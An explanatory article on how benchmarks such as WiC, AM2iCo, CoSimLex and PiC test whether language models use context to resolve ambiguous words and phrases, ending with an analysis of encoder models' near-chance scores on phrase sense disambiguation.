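# Do language models use context to interpret ambiguous phrases? Tests that pair one phrase with two contexts

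## Ambiguous phrases and what it means to use context

The English phrase "massive figure" has at least two meanings. It would mean a very large number in a passage about public spending and a huge physical shape in a passage about a statue. *PiC* (Pham, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase to introduce its benchmark, a standard set of test items for comparing models. Readers of English use the surrounding words to resolve this kind of ambiguity, mostly without noticing it.

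Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words, also arrive at the right meaning much of the time. A model could work out the meaning from the context, or it could return the phrase's usual meaning regardless of context. When the context calls for the usual meaning, both methods give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers therefore put the same phrase in two contexts that call for different meanings and check whether the model's answer changes.

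### Senses, default meanings and dictionaries

A sense is one of the meanings that a word or phrase can have. The default meaning is the sense that a reader or a model assigns when there is no context or when the context doesn't affect the answer. It is usually the most frequent sense. A sense inventory is a fixed list of a word's senses. Most research on English takes its inventory from WordNet, a dictionary database built at Princeton that groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept. Version 3.0 covers 147,306 words and 117,659 sets.

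Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of choosing the sense a word has in a given sentence from a sense inventory, which is a list of possible senses. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentence that calls Sirius the brightest star in the night sky. The system has to choose the astronomical sense of "star" rather than the celebrity or the shape.

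That choice is easy, but sense inventories also contain much finer distinctions. WordNet 3.1 lists eight senses for the noun "star", and two of them are astronomical, differing only in whether the object is visible from Earth at night. The lexicographer Kilgarriff (1997) argued in *I don't believe in word senses* that senses are abstractions from clusters of recorded uses, and that the clustering depends on the purposes of whoever does it. A model can therefore be marked wrong for missing a distinction that few readers would draw. This is hardly a problem for "massive figure", whose two meanings are far apart. But Pham and colleagues point out that no English dictionary lists the senses of multi-word noun phrases, so their benchmark relies on paraphrases written by language experts.

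A word's default meaning can vary with the type of text. In *Unsupervised Acquisition of Predominant Word Senses*, McCarthy, Koeling and colleagues (2007) observed that the first sense of "star" is the celestial body in SemCor, a corpus hand-labeled with WordNet senses, but would more likely be the celebrity in popular news. The first sense can also be arbitrary. WordNet listed "tiger" first as an audacious person because each of the word's two senses occurred once in SemCor and the software broke the tie arbitrarily. A researcher who treats the first dictionary entry as the default meaning will therefore sometimes have the wrong default and misread what a model is doing.

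### Why always choosing the most frequent sense scores well

The simplest possible word sense disambiguation (WSD) system ignores the sentence and picks the word's most frequent sense every time, which works surprisingly well. Using a very small dataset, Gale, Church and Yarowsky found in 1992 that such a system would be right 70% of the time on average. Kilgarriff (2004) recounts that result and offers a mathematical reason to expect it in *How Dominant is the Commonest Sense of a Word?*

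The model treats each sense as if it were a separate word, and supposes that senses, like words, follow Zipf's law: a few are very common, most are rare, and frequency multiplied by rank is roughly constant. The number of senses that occur exactly $x$ times in a corpus is then about $k/(x(x+1))$, where $k$ is a constant. Now take a word with two senses that occurs 101 times altogether. To count the ways of getting a particular split, multiply the number of senses available at each of the two frequencies:

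$$100:1 \quad \rightarrow \quad \frac{k}{100 \cdot 101} \cdot \frac{k}{1 \cdot 2} = \frac{k^2}{20{,}200}$$

$$51:50 \quad \rightarrow \quad \frac{k}{51 \cdot 52} \cdot \frac{k}{50 \cdot 51} = \frac{k^2}{6{,}762{,}600}$$

Under the idealised law, the lopsided split is about 335 times as likely as the even one. With real word counts from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, it is 99 times as likely.

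Kilgarriff says the assumptions are false, since a word's senses are often related and shade into one another. The model fits "pike" the fish and "pike" the weapon, but not the several meanings of "generous". The pattern in SemCor is accordingly weaker. Only 16 two-sense words occur about 100 times there, and their most common sense accounts for 79% of uses on average, while the model predicts about 95%. One sense still dominates enough to make the strategy of ignoring context a serious competitor.

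For many years the first-sense rule beat most WSD systems. McCarthy and colleagues report that only 5 of the 26 systems in the English all-words task of Senseval-3, a 2004 evaluation, did better than the rule. The rule scored 61.5% and the best system 65%. Loureiro and colleagues report that the rule scored 64.8 out of 100 on a later collection that merges five such test sets, and 76.2 when related senses count as one.

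Current models do much better than the rule of always choosing a word's most frequent sense. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman et al., 2026) corrected the labels of a standard test set and scored dozens of language models on it. The rule scored 61.6%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 95.6%. Choosing the default meaning cannot explain the model's score, because the rule fails on 38.4% of the items and GPT-5.5 fails on only 4.4%. Even if all of the model's errors fell on items where the rule fails, it would still have answered nearly nine in ten of those items correctly. This is strong evidence about one task, in which the model receives a list of possible senses and chooses one. It is not evidence about the smaller models of a few years earlier, and it is only weak evidence about phrases that no dictionary lists.

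A system can also score well on average while failing completely on particular words. Loureiro and colleagues built a dataset of twenty nouns from Wikipedia, including "pitcher". In its test portion, 2,806 sentences are about the baseball player and 13 are about the container. A system that always answers "baseball player" is right in 99.5% of cases but never identifies the container. Macro-F1 reveals this failure because it scores each sense separately and then averages the scores with equal weight. The system scores nearly 100 for the player and zero for the container, so its macro-F1 is 49.9.

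Giving both senses the same number of test items solves this problem. A system that ignores context then scores only 50% when there are two senses, however rare one of them is in ordinary writing. But the test no longer resembles ordinary writing. A model that scores 55% on evenly split pairs may still make few mistakes in daily use, where the usual sense is mostly the right one.

A model can also use both frequency and context. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) studies the verbs "may" and "must", each of which can express either what someone is allowed or obliged to do ("you must leave") or how likely something is ("you must be tired"). It reports that extra conversational context substantially improved the results of larger models, and that larger models trained on general text did better on whichever sense of the verb was dominant. It concludes that sufficiently large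 models can tell the senses apart through frequency biases or through contextual cues. A correct answer on the dominant sense could therefore come from either.

### How a model turns a phrase into numbers

Many of the tests look at a model's internal representations as well as its answers. A model represents a piece of text as a vector, or long list of numbers, called an embedding. Older systems such as Word2vec stored one fixed vector per word, so "bed" had the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about sleep. An encoder model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes a new vector for each word after reading the text on both sides of it.

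For a phrase, there has to be some way of combining the vectors of its words. Pham and colleagues follow a method from Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*. To get the contextual embedding of "massive figure", they feed the whole sentence into the model. The sentence passes through a stack of processing layers (twelve in the smaller version of BERT), and each layer recalculates the vector of every word in the light of the others. They then take the vectors that come out of the last layer, keep the ones for "massive" and "figure", discard the rest and average what is left, number by number. If the phrase runs from position $a$ to position $b$ in the sentence, and $\mathbf{e}_x$ is the last-layer vector at position $x$, the embedding is

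$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{1}{b-a+1}\sum_{x=a}^{b} \mathbf{e}_x$$

This average does not include the other words of the sentence, but they can still influence it because the layers mix information between all the words before the averaging.

The context-free embedding comes from the same model and the same averaging, but the input is the phrase alone. "Massive" and "figure" can still affect each other, so the result is more than the sum of two separate word meanings. But it is identical for every occurrence of the phrase, so no comparison based on it can distinguish the number sense from the shape sense.

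To compare two embeddings, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A simple classifier counts two expressions as having the same meaning when their similarity is above a threshold tuned on example data. If the contextual embedding of "massive figure" carries the intended sense, it should be closer to "large number" in one passage and closer to "huge shape" in the other.

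To count as evidence that a model uses context, the two contextual embeddings must move towards the right sense. A difference between them is not enough, because almost any change to a sentence slightly shifts the vectors of all its words, whether or not the meaning changes. Early evidence on phrases was discouraging. Yu and Ettinger compared cosine similarities from BERT and four related models with people's ratings of how similar two phrases are. The two agreed well at first, but when the comparison covered only pairs made of the same words in reverse order, such as "law school" and "school law", the agreement dropped sharply, often to about zero for phrases presented alone. Sentence context helped somewhat. They take this to mean that the embeddings mostly recorded which words the phrase contained, with little sign of the meaning the words form together.

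Researchers can also have a model perform a task directly, through fine-tuning or prompting. In fine-tuning, which was the usual approach with encoder models, they train an existing model further on labelled examples of the task, which adjusts its internal parameters. In prompting, they leave the model unchanged and give it written instructions, and a generative model replies in text. Philippov and colleagues, for example, prompt models with a passage in which an old stone church stands among "fields", list 17 WordNet senses of "field", and ask for the number of the best one. Results from the two approaches need separate treatment because a fine-tuned model may have learned patterns from the training examples that have little to do with meaning.

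### Three ways to reach an answer

A model may use a phrase together with its context, ignore the context, or use the context and ignore the phrase. The third possibility complicates the tests. *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets* (Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen, 2021) separates the three cases by giving BERT the full input, the target word alone, or the context with the target word hidden.

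One of their examples tests whether "breed" has the same meaning in "a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "the breed of tulip". The official answer is no, and both BERT and the human judges gave it when they had the full sentences. Given only the word, BERT answered that the meanings were the same, as expected from two identical inputs. When the word was hidden, people filled both gaps with "type" and so judged the meanings to be the same. BERT still answered that they were different, and it gave that answer again when "type" actually stood in both sentences. Its answer, which was scored as correct on the original item, seems to have followed the difference between entrepreneurs and tulips, regardless of the word being compared.

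The table sets out what each behaviour predicts under three kinds of change.

| Behaviour | Same expression, contexts call for different senses | Same expression, contexts differ but the sense does not | Same context, different expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the expression alone | Same answer twice, so at most one is right | Same answer twice | Answer depends only on the new expression |
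| Relies on the context alone | Answer changes, and both may be right | Answer may change when it should not | Answer stays the same, even if the meaning has changed |
| Combines the two | Answer changes, and both are right | Same answer twice | Answer fits the new expression in that context |

Tests that pair one expression with two contexts are based on the first column of predictions, and they clearly identify the first behaviour. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) designed the *WiC* benchmark this way. Each item shows the same word in two sentences, and the model must judge whether the meaning is the same, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. A fixed embedding of the word is identical in both sentences, so a model that uses only that embedding does no better than guessing. The benchmark of Pham and colleagues applies the same logic to "massive figure" and several thousand other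 phrases. The encoder models of 2022 nearly always found the phrase but chose between its two occurrences only a little better than chance.

Pairs in which the context changes but the sense stays the same are also a useful check. One of the Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados pairs uses "window" for the time left to catch some thieves and for two hours of clear weather. The sense is the same, but a model that only compares topics will tend to call the two uses different because their topics are unrelated.

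A high score on paired contexts is harder to interpret than a low one. Suppose one passage is full of budgets and percentages, the other describes a bronze statue, and the model has to say in which one "massive figure" means a large number. It could choose the passage about budgets without processing the phrase. Varying only the context won't expose this shortcut, because a model using it would also change its answer with the context. The test also has to hide or replace the phrase. People do depend on both the expression and its context, since Liu and colleagues found that human judges did much worse with only the word or only the context than with both.

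## How tests pair one expression with two contexts

For several years after 2012, the standard test of whether word representations respond to context was the Stanford Contextual Word Similarity dataset. It contains 2,003 pairs of words, with each word in its own Wikipedia passage. Ten crowdworkers rated how similar the words in each pair were. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found that fixed Word2vec embeddings, which don't use the passages, could do better on this test than people. The embeddings' rank correlation with the average ratings was 0.65, where 1 means both rank the pairs in the same order. An individual rater's correlation with the average of the other raters was only 0.52.

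A model can pass the human ceiling here because the raters disagreed so much. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.35. Averaging ten ratings gives a steadier score than any single rating, so a model that tracks the average can easily outdo a single person. In *CoSimLex*, Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2019) suspected that the layout partly caused the disagreement, because the two words were in bold and raters could find them without reading the passages. When they tried bold type in their own pilot, annotators agreed less and their ratings changed less with the context.

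The choice of words also made context unnecessary. Only 8% of the pairs repeat the same word. The rest use different words, such as "bank" in a passage about the Des Moines River and "money" in one about money laundering. Fixed embeddings give a usable estimate of how similar two different words are, but they don't help when both passages use the same word.

Erk and colleagues used that design as early as 2009 in a dataset called Usim, which Garí Soler, Apidianaki and Allauzen (2019) describe in *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes*. Usim has ten sentences for each of 56 words, and annotators rated how similar in meaning pairs of uses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Two uses of "paper" to mean a newspaper averaged 4.34, while a pair with "coach" meaning a trainer in one sentence and a bus in the other averaged 1.5. Usim is small, so Garí Soler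 and colleagues had to gather extra pairs from another corpus to train their models.

### Building WiC from dictionary examples

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados got many more pairs for Word-in-Context (WiC) by taking the labels from dictionaries, which illustrate word senses with example sentences. Two examples of a word make a "yes" item if they are listed under the same sense and a "no" item if they are listed under different senses. The researchers initially collected 23,949 examples from WordNet, 10,564 from the volunteer-written Wiktionary and 636 from VerbNet, a database of English verbs. An existing mapping linked Wiktionary and VerbNet to WordNet's senses.

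Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados filled the test and development sets first, using at most three items per word and no sentence twice. They drew the training set from the remaining items, excluding any that shared a sentence with either of those sets. Only 36% of the words in the test set also occur in the training set, so a model can't do well by memorising how particular words are used.

The dictionary labels reflected WordNet's fine distinctions between senses. WordNet lists more than 40 senses of the verb "run", among them "move fast" and "travel rapidly". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore dropped every pair whose two senses are direct neighbours or sisters in WordNet's network, or fall into the same one of its 44 broad categories, such as shape or substance. To see whether this helped, they gave annotators a sample of the discarded pairs. The annotators matched the dictionary's label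 on 57% of them, compared with 80% of the pairs that were kept.

That 80% is the usual human ceiling for WiC, and it comes from four samples of 100 items, with individual scores between 79% and 82%. The annotators had no dictionary and didn't know how many senses a word was supposed to have. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados expected that definitions would have raised the scores substantially. A model that scores above 80% has matched WordNet's labels more closely than readers who had never seen WordNet's senses, but some of that advantage could come from having learned in training how WordNet divides words into senses.

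The finished dataset has 5,428 training items, 638 development items and 1,400 test items, each testing a noun or a verb. The best early model, the larger version of BERT, scored only 65.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. It used a similarity threshold and no fine-tuning.

One baseline averages the Word2vec vectors of all the words in each sentence and compares the two averages, so the target word counts no more than any other. It scored 58.7%, slightly above the best result of 57.7% from ELMo, a contextual model from just before BERT. A model can evidently get more than halfway from chance to BERT's score by comparing whole sentences. Later researchers measured this shortcut by hiding the target word.

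### Changing the language and the source of the labels

WiC covers one language and depends on one dictionary's division of words into senses. In *XL-WiC*, Raganato, Pasini and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to twelve more languages and produced over 80,000 items. For nine of the languages, they used a WordNet in that language with enough example sentences. For French, German and Italian, they used Wiktionary, which does not link related senses, so they could not filter out near-identical ones.

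Their human checks give an idea of how much that filter matters. Native speakers agreed with 74% of the labels in German and 78% in Italian. For comparison, Raganato and colleagues also built a small filtered Italian set from WordNet, where agreement was 82%. The filter can't be the whole explanation, though, since agreement was only 75% for Japanese and 76% for Korean, which both had it. Agreement was much higher for Farsi, at 97%. The Farsi WordNet gives only one example for each group of synonyms, so an annotator paired the example sentences by hand and was told to keep to distinctions that people can easily interpret. When people agree with the labels this often, a model's mistakes are more likely to reflect its own limits than problems with the dictionary.

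Martelli, Kalach and colleagues (2021) went further in *SemEval-2021 Task 2* by having people choose and label every pair. Their dataset, MCL-WiC, covers Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Russian, and also pairs English sentences with sentences in each of the other four languages. It includes adjectives and adverbs as well as nouns and verbs. Half of the sentence pairs come from United Nations documents and half from Wikipedia. Eight annotators worked on it for about six months. They consulted several dictionaries, marked two uses as the same only when one definition fitted both, and had to support each "same" label with a synonym or paraphrase.

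On a sample of 500 English pairs from MCL-WiC, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.968, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This figure and WiC's 80% measure different things. The MCL-WiC checkers had the same guidelines as the original annotators, so their agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently. WiC's annotators had no such rules, so their score is closer to how often an ordinary reader would agree with the labels.

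MCL-WiC also gives each word two items that share a sentence. For "leave", an English sentence about people who "left their homelands" is paired once with a sentence in which a choice "should be left entirely to the parties" and once with a sentence about "leaving no room" for improvement. Sharing a sentence was meant to save annotators' time, and it doesn't guarantee that the two items have different answers. Here the right answer is "different" both times, so a model that always answers "different" for this word would get both items right.

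### A definition in place of the second sentence

In all of these datasets, a model has to work out two meanings and compare them. *WiC-TSV* (Breit, Revenko and colleagues, 2020) supplies one of the meanings. It replaces the second sentence with a description of a single sense, and the model decides whether the word has that sense in the remaining sentence. The description may be a definition, a broader term such as "cocktail" for "Bellini", or both. One item describes the Bellini cocktail and gives a sentence about visiting "the Bellini retrospective at the Quirinale". The correct answer is no, and a system can give it without a list of everything that "Bellini" might mean.

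Breit and colleagues built these items from WiC's noun items. They split each item into its two sentences and looked up the noun's WordNet sense in both. Where the senses differed, they swapped the definitions, so that each sentence came with the wrong one. They kept only one half of each item, because otherwise the definition from a "yes" item would have appeared twice in the data and each definition from a "no" item only once. A program could then have predicted the answers by counting definitions, without using the sentences.

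The dataset has 3,832 items. The test portion includes 589 items from three specialised fields: cocktails, medicine and computing. These use only 25 target words, in many different contexts. People scored 85.3% overall, with 82.1% on the general items and 92.0% on the cocktails. The specialised items are probably easier for people because the senses are further apart, such as a painter and a drink. But about 85% of the items come directly from WiC, as *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) points out, so their labels still derive from WordNet, even though the model never sees WordNet's list of senses.

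### Keeping the context and changing the word

None of these changes stops a model from answering based on the context alone. To address this, *AM2iCo* (Liu, Ponti and colleagues, 2021) added items in which the context stays the same and the target word changes.

Their labels come from Wikipedia's links. When an article mentions "Apollo", its editors may link the word to the page about the Greek god or the one about the spaceflight programme. Two mentions that link to the same page have the same meaning, and two that link to different pages usually don't. Each item pairs a word in an English passage with a word in one of 14 other languages, and links between Wikipedia's language editions show which pages cover the same subject. This method needs no dictionary, so it works for languages such as Basque, Kazakh and Urdu, and it includes many names that WordNet lacks.

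Wikipedia also draws some distinctions too finely. "China" can link to a page about the republic of 1912–1949 or to one about the short-lived empire of 1915–1916, and human checkers treated such pairs as having the same meaning. Liu, Ponti and colleagues therefore kept a "different" pair only if both pages appear on one of Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and share no category or parent category. Human accuracy then rose from 74% to 88% for Chinese and from 76% to 94% for German. It averages 90.6% across all the languages, about ten points above human accuracy on WiC.

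An adversarial item is a same-meaning pair in which one target has been moved to a related word in the same passage. In one original pair, "Apollo" in an English passage about Moon landings and its Chinese equivalent in a passage about a launch site both refer to the space programme. The adversarial version keeps both passages but marks "NASA" as the Chinese target. A model that relies only on the passages' shared topic of spaceflight will still answer "same", which is now wrong. Adversarial items make up about a quarter of the dataset.

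### Similarity that changes by degrees

A yes-or-no question about senses misses much of what context does, such as changing how similar two words seem when neither changes its sense. In a baking recipe, butter seems closer to margarine than to olive oil because butter and margarine are solid. In an article about vegan cooking, margarine seems closer to olive oil because both come from plants. Armendariz and colleagues built CoSimLex to measure such shifts.

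Each entry is a pair of different words and two short Wikipedia passages that each contain both words. Annotators rate how similar the words are in each passage. The pair stays fixed and only the shared context changes, unlike in the Stanford dataset, where each word had its own passage. "Water" and "ice" had an average rating of 2.57 in one passage and 8.13 in the other, and the highest averages in the dataset are close to 10.

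To discourage annotators from skipping the text, the procedure first showed them a passage with nothing highlighted and had them write down two words that it brought to mind. They then saw the two target words in bold and rated them. For English, 27 people rated each pair in one passage and another 27 rated it in the other. The average correlation between a rating and the mean rating was 0.77, compared with 0.52 for the Stanford dataset.

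To find passages that would change how similar two words seem, Armendariz and colleagues used ELMo and BERT to score the words' similarity in every candidate passage. For each word pair, they kept the passages with the highest and lowest scores, eight in all for English, and an expert picked two. The ratings still differed significantly between the two passages (at the 5% level) for only 61% of the 341 English pairs. Context often changes similarity too little to measure, even in passages chosen because it should change most. The proportions were similar for Croatian and Slovene, with just over 110 pairs each. The Finnish part has only 25 pairs.

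The main score measures how well a model predicts the change from one passage to the other. If $m_i$ is the change in similarity that the model predicts for word pair $i$, and $h_i$ is the change in the average human rating, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

Unlike an ordinary correlation, this version does not subtract the average change from every value, so a model scores points for predicting the right direction. With context-free embeddings, every $m_i$ is zero and the model scores zero. A separate score compares the ratings themselves. A context-free model could still do fairly well on that score, since "mother" and "guardian" are moderately similar in most contexts.

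### From Wikipedia to phrases with two meanings

Every dataset discussed so far deals mainly with single words. Pham and colleagues wanted phrases for Phrase-in-Context (PiC). They had no dictionary of phrase senses, so they had to search Wikipedia for phrases used with two different meanings.

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles that are not empty | 6.27 million articles |
| Noun phrases of two or more words, each with its sentence | 286.78 million |
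| Phrases that occur in more than one sentence | 17.96 million |
| Phrases that contain a word from WiC | 6.5 million |
| Phrases with two dissimilar sentences | 600,000 triplets |
| Triplets without proper nouns or damaged pages | 475,000 |
| Triplets selected for annotation | 19,500 |
| Triplets that experts annotated | 15,021 |
| Yes/no labels that passed the checks | 13,413 |
| Items for phrase sense disambiguation | 4,858 |

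The software first stripped articles and similar words from the edges of each phrase, so "a massive figure" became "massive figure". It then kept only phrases with at least one of the 2,345 ambiguous words in WiC, because a phrase is more likely to have two meanings if one of its words does, as "figure" does. Pham and colleagues found that this filter greatly improved their chances of finding ambiguous phrases.

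Pham and colleagues searched for dissimilar contexts with SimCSE, a model that turns sentences into vectors and places sentences with similar meanings close together. For each phrase, they took up to 32 sentences and compared them two at a time. They kept a pair if the cosine similarity was between −0.3 and 0.2 and the lengths differed by fewer than four words. They limited the length difference because two sentences of very different lengths often get a low similarity whatever they mean. Each remaining triplet consisted of a phrase and the two Wikipedia pages where it occurs. They then used SimCSE to compare the lists of categories that Wikipedia assigns to the two pages, ranked the triplets by how unrelated the topics were, and kept the top 19,500 for the next step.

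Pham and colleagues hired 13 native English speakers with professional writing experience as annotators, paying them $30 an hour through the freelance platform Upwork. The annotators could skip cases they weren't sure of, and they completed 15,021. For each case, they read five sentences from each page, paraphrased the phrase once to fit each page, and said whether it meant the same thing on both. Each paraphrase needed at least two words and had to share as few words as possible with the original phrase and the other paraphrase; otherwise, a model could have matched words instead of meanings.

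Around 1,000 crowdworkers then checked the annotations, with one worker per annotation. They accepted 22,496 of the 30,042 paraphrases and 10,043 of the 15,021 yes/no answers. Five more experts reviewed everything the crowdworkers had rejected and restored 5,829 paraphrases and 3,370 yes/no answers. An annotation therefore needed approval from only one checker, in either round. Crowdworkers had rejected about a quarter of the 13,413 yes/no answers that were kept. Some crowdworkers were no doubt careless, but others may have seen phrases whose meanings on the two pages really are hard to tell apart.

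### Three tasks from the same annotations

The experts' answers for "massive figure" show how one triplet becomes several kinds of test item. On one page, a young man in an Austrian parade carries "a massive figure made of wood or aluminum" representing Samson. On the other, the Honda Activa scooter is the biggest contributor to a "massive figure" of 25 million sales in India. The annotator rephrased the first as "huge model" and the second as "giant number", and answered that the meanings differ.

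In the *phrase similarity* task, the model sees one sentence twice, once with the original phrase and once with a paraphrase, and decides whether the two phrases mean the same thing in that sentence. For the Samson sentence, the answer is "yes" when the paraphrase is "huge model" and "no" when it is "giant number", because people don't carry giant numbers made of wood. Both paraphrases are reasonable readings of "massive figure" on its own, so the phrases alone don't determine the answer. This reverses the WiC design by keeping the context and changing the expression. After three more experts checked the items, 10,004 remained, half "yes" and half "no".

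The "no" items were weaker in the first version, which the project page of Adobe Research and Auburn University still describes. It had about 56,000 items, and half of them were "no" items made by randomly replacing half of the words in a paraphrase. A model could reject most such phrases without looking at the sentence. In the current version it has to consider the sentence, but it might still answer "no" without comparing the phrases, because the altered sentence makes little sense, as when it describes a giant number made of wood.

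In the phrase retrieval task, the model receives "huge model" and has to find the phrase with the same meaning, "massive figure", in the page about Samson. One version uses a passage of about 11 sentences and has 28,147 items. The other uses the whole page and has 28,098 items, because Pham and colleagues removed those whose page contained the paraphrase itself. The task tests whether a model can recognise a paraphrase among many candidates, but it doesn't test disambiguation, because the document doesn't contrast the phrase's two meanings. A model that links "massive figure" to "huge model" regardless of context can find the answer.

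*Phrase sense disambiguation (PSD)* joins the passages about Samson and Honda into a single document of about 22 sentences, in which "massive figure" appears exactly twice. Given "huge model", the language model has to mark the phrase in the Samson passage, and given "giant number", the one in the Honda passage. Only triplets whose two meanings differ suit this task. The answer has the same wording in both places, so the usual score, exact match (EM), counts either one as correct. A stricter score, EM+loc, gives credit only if the model marks the phrase in the right passage.

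### What the selection leaves out

Pham and colleagues list three filters that bias the collection. One requires every phrase to contain a word from WiC. They write that without this filter, the same number of examples would have taken much more annotation. As a result, PiC mostly captures phrases that are ambiguous because one of their words is ambiguous. Expressions whose second meaning belongs to the whole phrase, as with many idioms, need a separate test, such as the DICE benchmark of idioms in literal and figurative use.

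The other two biases come from using SimCSE to choose sentences with dissimilar meanings and pages on dissimilar topics. PiC therefore provides little evidence about phrases that change their meaning within one subject, where a reader needs finer clues than a switch from parades to scooters. The dissimilar topics should also make PSD easier, because the topic of the passage is often enough to identify the right meaning. This makes the low scores of the 2022 models more striking, since overly similar contexts can't explain them.

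PiC also covers only English noun phrases of two or more words, and it excludes proper names. Pham and colleagues defend the focus on noun phrases by noting that they made up about 80% of a sample of 4,496 Yahoo search queries. That is a good reason to use noun phrases in a test of search engines, but not to expect the same results for verbs, longer expressions or other languages.

How to read the PSD scores depends on how often the right answer comes first. A model that always marks the first occurrence of the phrase will score 50% if the right answer comes first in half of the items, but more if the right answer usually comes first. An even split is guaranteed if every document appears twice, once with each paraphrase, because the right answer is then in the first passage for one item and in the second for the other.

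The dataset card from Pham and colleagues, which documents the download, doesn't settle either point, and its section on biases is blank. Its one sample item has the query "previous exams" and a document that uses "past examinations" both for studies of finches and for old tests that students keep on file. The right answer is in the passage about old tests.

The published counts suggest that PSD, like phrase retrieval, uses both paraphrases as queries. Phrase retrieval has 28,147 items for 13,458 different phrases, or 2.09 per phrase, and Pham and colleagues report 4,858 PSD items for 2,314 different phrases, or 2.10 per phrase. Their worked examples, including "massive figure", also show one document with two queries. If PSD does use both, the correct occurrence comes first about half the time, and 50% is the right benchmark for a model that finds the phrase but ignores its meaning. Each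 item records the position of its answer, so anyone with the data can check this by counting how often the correct occurrence comes first. They would also need to check which version they have, because the dataset card lists over 28,000 items and the paper reports 4,858.

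## What happened when both senses of a phrase appeared in one document

Pham and colleagues trained their models on phrase retrieval, where the target phrase occurs once in each passage. They then tested the same models, without further training, on phrase sense disambiguation (PSD), where the phrase occurs twice.

They used eight encoder models: BERT in two sizes, four of its relatives (PhraseBERT, SpanBERT, SentenceBERT and SimCSE), and two sizes of Longformer, which can read much longer texts. They gave each model an extra layer that scores every position in the document as a possible start and a possible end of the answer. The resulting span-selection model reads the paraphrase followed by the document, then marks the stretch of text with the best scores. They trained each model for two passes over the 20,147 retrieval training items.

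On 5,000 new retrieval items, the models marked exactly the right phrase 93.56% of the time on average. The weakest scored 92.9% and the strongest 94.3%.

Most people did worse than the models when Pham and colleagues gave them tests of 20 retrieval items each. About 20 graduate students averaged 73.6%, and five writing experts averaged 82.0%. Five more experts, who first took a practice test and got feedback on it, averaged 90.5%. The best score was 95%, and the researchers treat it as the ceiling for the task, but it is a rough figure because it comes from four people who each got one of 20 items wrong. Some of their wrong answers were reasonable readings of the passage, and the researchers estimate that about 5% of the labels are faulty. The models' small lead over the trained experts is also partly due to training on about a thousand times as many examples.

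### The right phrase in the wrong passage

On PSD, the models found the phrase as reliably as before, averaging 94.01% on exact match (EM), which accepts either occurrence. The average fell to 55.39% under EM+loc, which also requires the right occurrence. The table's last column divides EM+loc by EM to show how often each model chose the right occurrence when it found the phrase.

| Model | Retrieval, EM | PSD, EM | PSD, EM+loc | Right occurrence once found |
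|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBERT | 93.42 | 92.98 | 51.67 | 55.6% |
| SpanBERT | 93.50 | 92.26 | 52.20 | 56.6% |
| SentenceBERT | 93.24 | 93.21 | 52.74 | 56.6% |
| SimCSE | 92.90 | 92.96 | 53.83 | 57.9% |
| BERT | 93.26 | 93.50 | 54.84 | 58.7% |
| BERT-Large | 93.64 | 94.67 | 55.43 | 58.6% |
| Longformer-Large | 94.28 | 96.32 | 59.72 | 62.0% |
| Longformer | 94.26 | 96.17 | 62.72 | 65.2% |
| Average | 93.56 | 94.01 | 55.39 | 58.9% |

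A model that finds the phrase and then tosses a coin would be right half the time. To see how far the average model was from that, suppose it recognises the intended sense in a share $r$ of the items and guesses in the rest. It is then right in all of the items it recognises and in half of the others:

$$r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{55.39}{94.01} \approx 0.589 \quad \Rightarrow \quad r \approx 0.18$$

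By this estimate, the average model worked out the sense in about 18% of the items where it found the phrase, compared with 11% for PhraseBERT and 30% for the smaller Longformer. The estimate assumes that the right answer comes first in half of the items, which the published counts of phrases and queries suggest but don't prove.

In Pham and colleagues' results, the models marked the phrase in the right passage in 55.4% of all items and in the wrong one in 38.6%, although the researchers write that the models "mostly" marked the wrong one. The models were nearer to guessing than to making the same mistake consistently, but they did a little better than guessing. Even PhraseBERT found the phrase in about 4,500 items, and random guessing would almost never be right 55.6% of the time over that many items.

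The average doesn't show how often a model changed its answer when the paraphrase changed. If each document comes with two paraphrases, a model that marks the same occurrence for both gets one right and one wrong, while one that switches may get both right or both wrong. The average depends only on the difference between how often those last two outcomes occur, so an 18-point difference could mean the model got both right in 18% of documents and never got both wrong, or got both right in 30% and both wrong in 12%. Counting results by document would distinguish these cases.

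In the three failures that Pham and colleagues print, the larger Longformer marked the same occurrence of the phrase for both paraphrases. In one document, "storage needs" appears in a passage about bubble memory, a computer storage technology of the 1970s, and in another about a lighthouse. The model marked the lighthouse passage both times, correctly for "storehouse purposes" and incorrectly for "data caching". In another document, it marked the phrase about scooter sales for both "huge model" and "giant number". In a document about the Argentine leader Perón and a parachute called Petra, it marked "unrivalled power" in the passage about Perón both times.

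To choose the right occurrence, a model has to work out which passage gives the phrase the same meaning as the paraphrase, not just detect that the two passages differ. The researchers had used a version of SimCSE to find dissimilar contexts, but the span-selection model built on SimCSE chose the right occurrence only 57.9% of the time.

### Why phrase retrieval did not reveal the problem

In phrase retrieval, a model can link "massive figure" to "huge model" or "giant number" without checking which meaning the passage calls for.

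A model could give "massive figure" a single blended meaning that is close to both paraphrases and still get both retrieval items right. Nothing in the training would correct this. When PSD puts the two passages together, the model can find "massive figure" for either paraphrase, but the blended meaning doesn't help it choose between the two occurrences.

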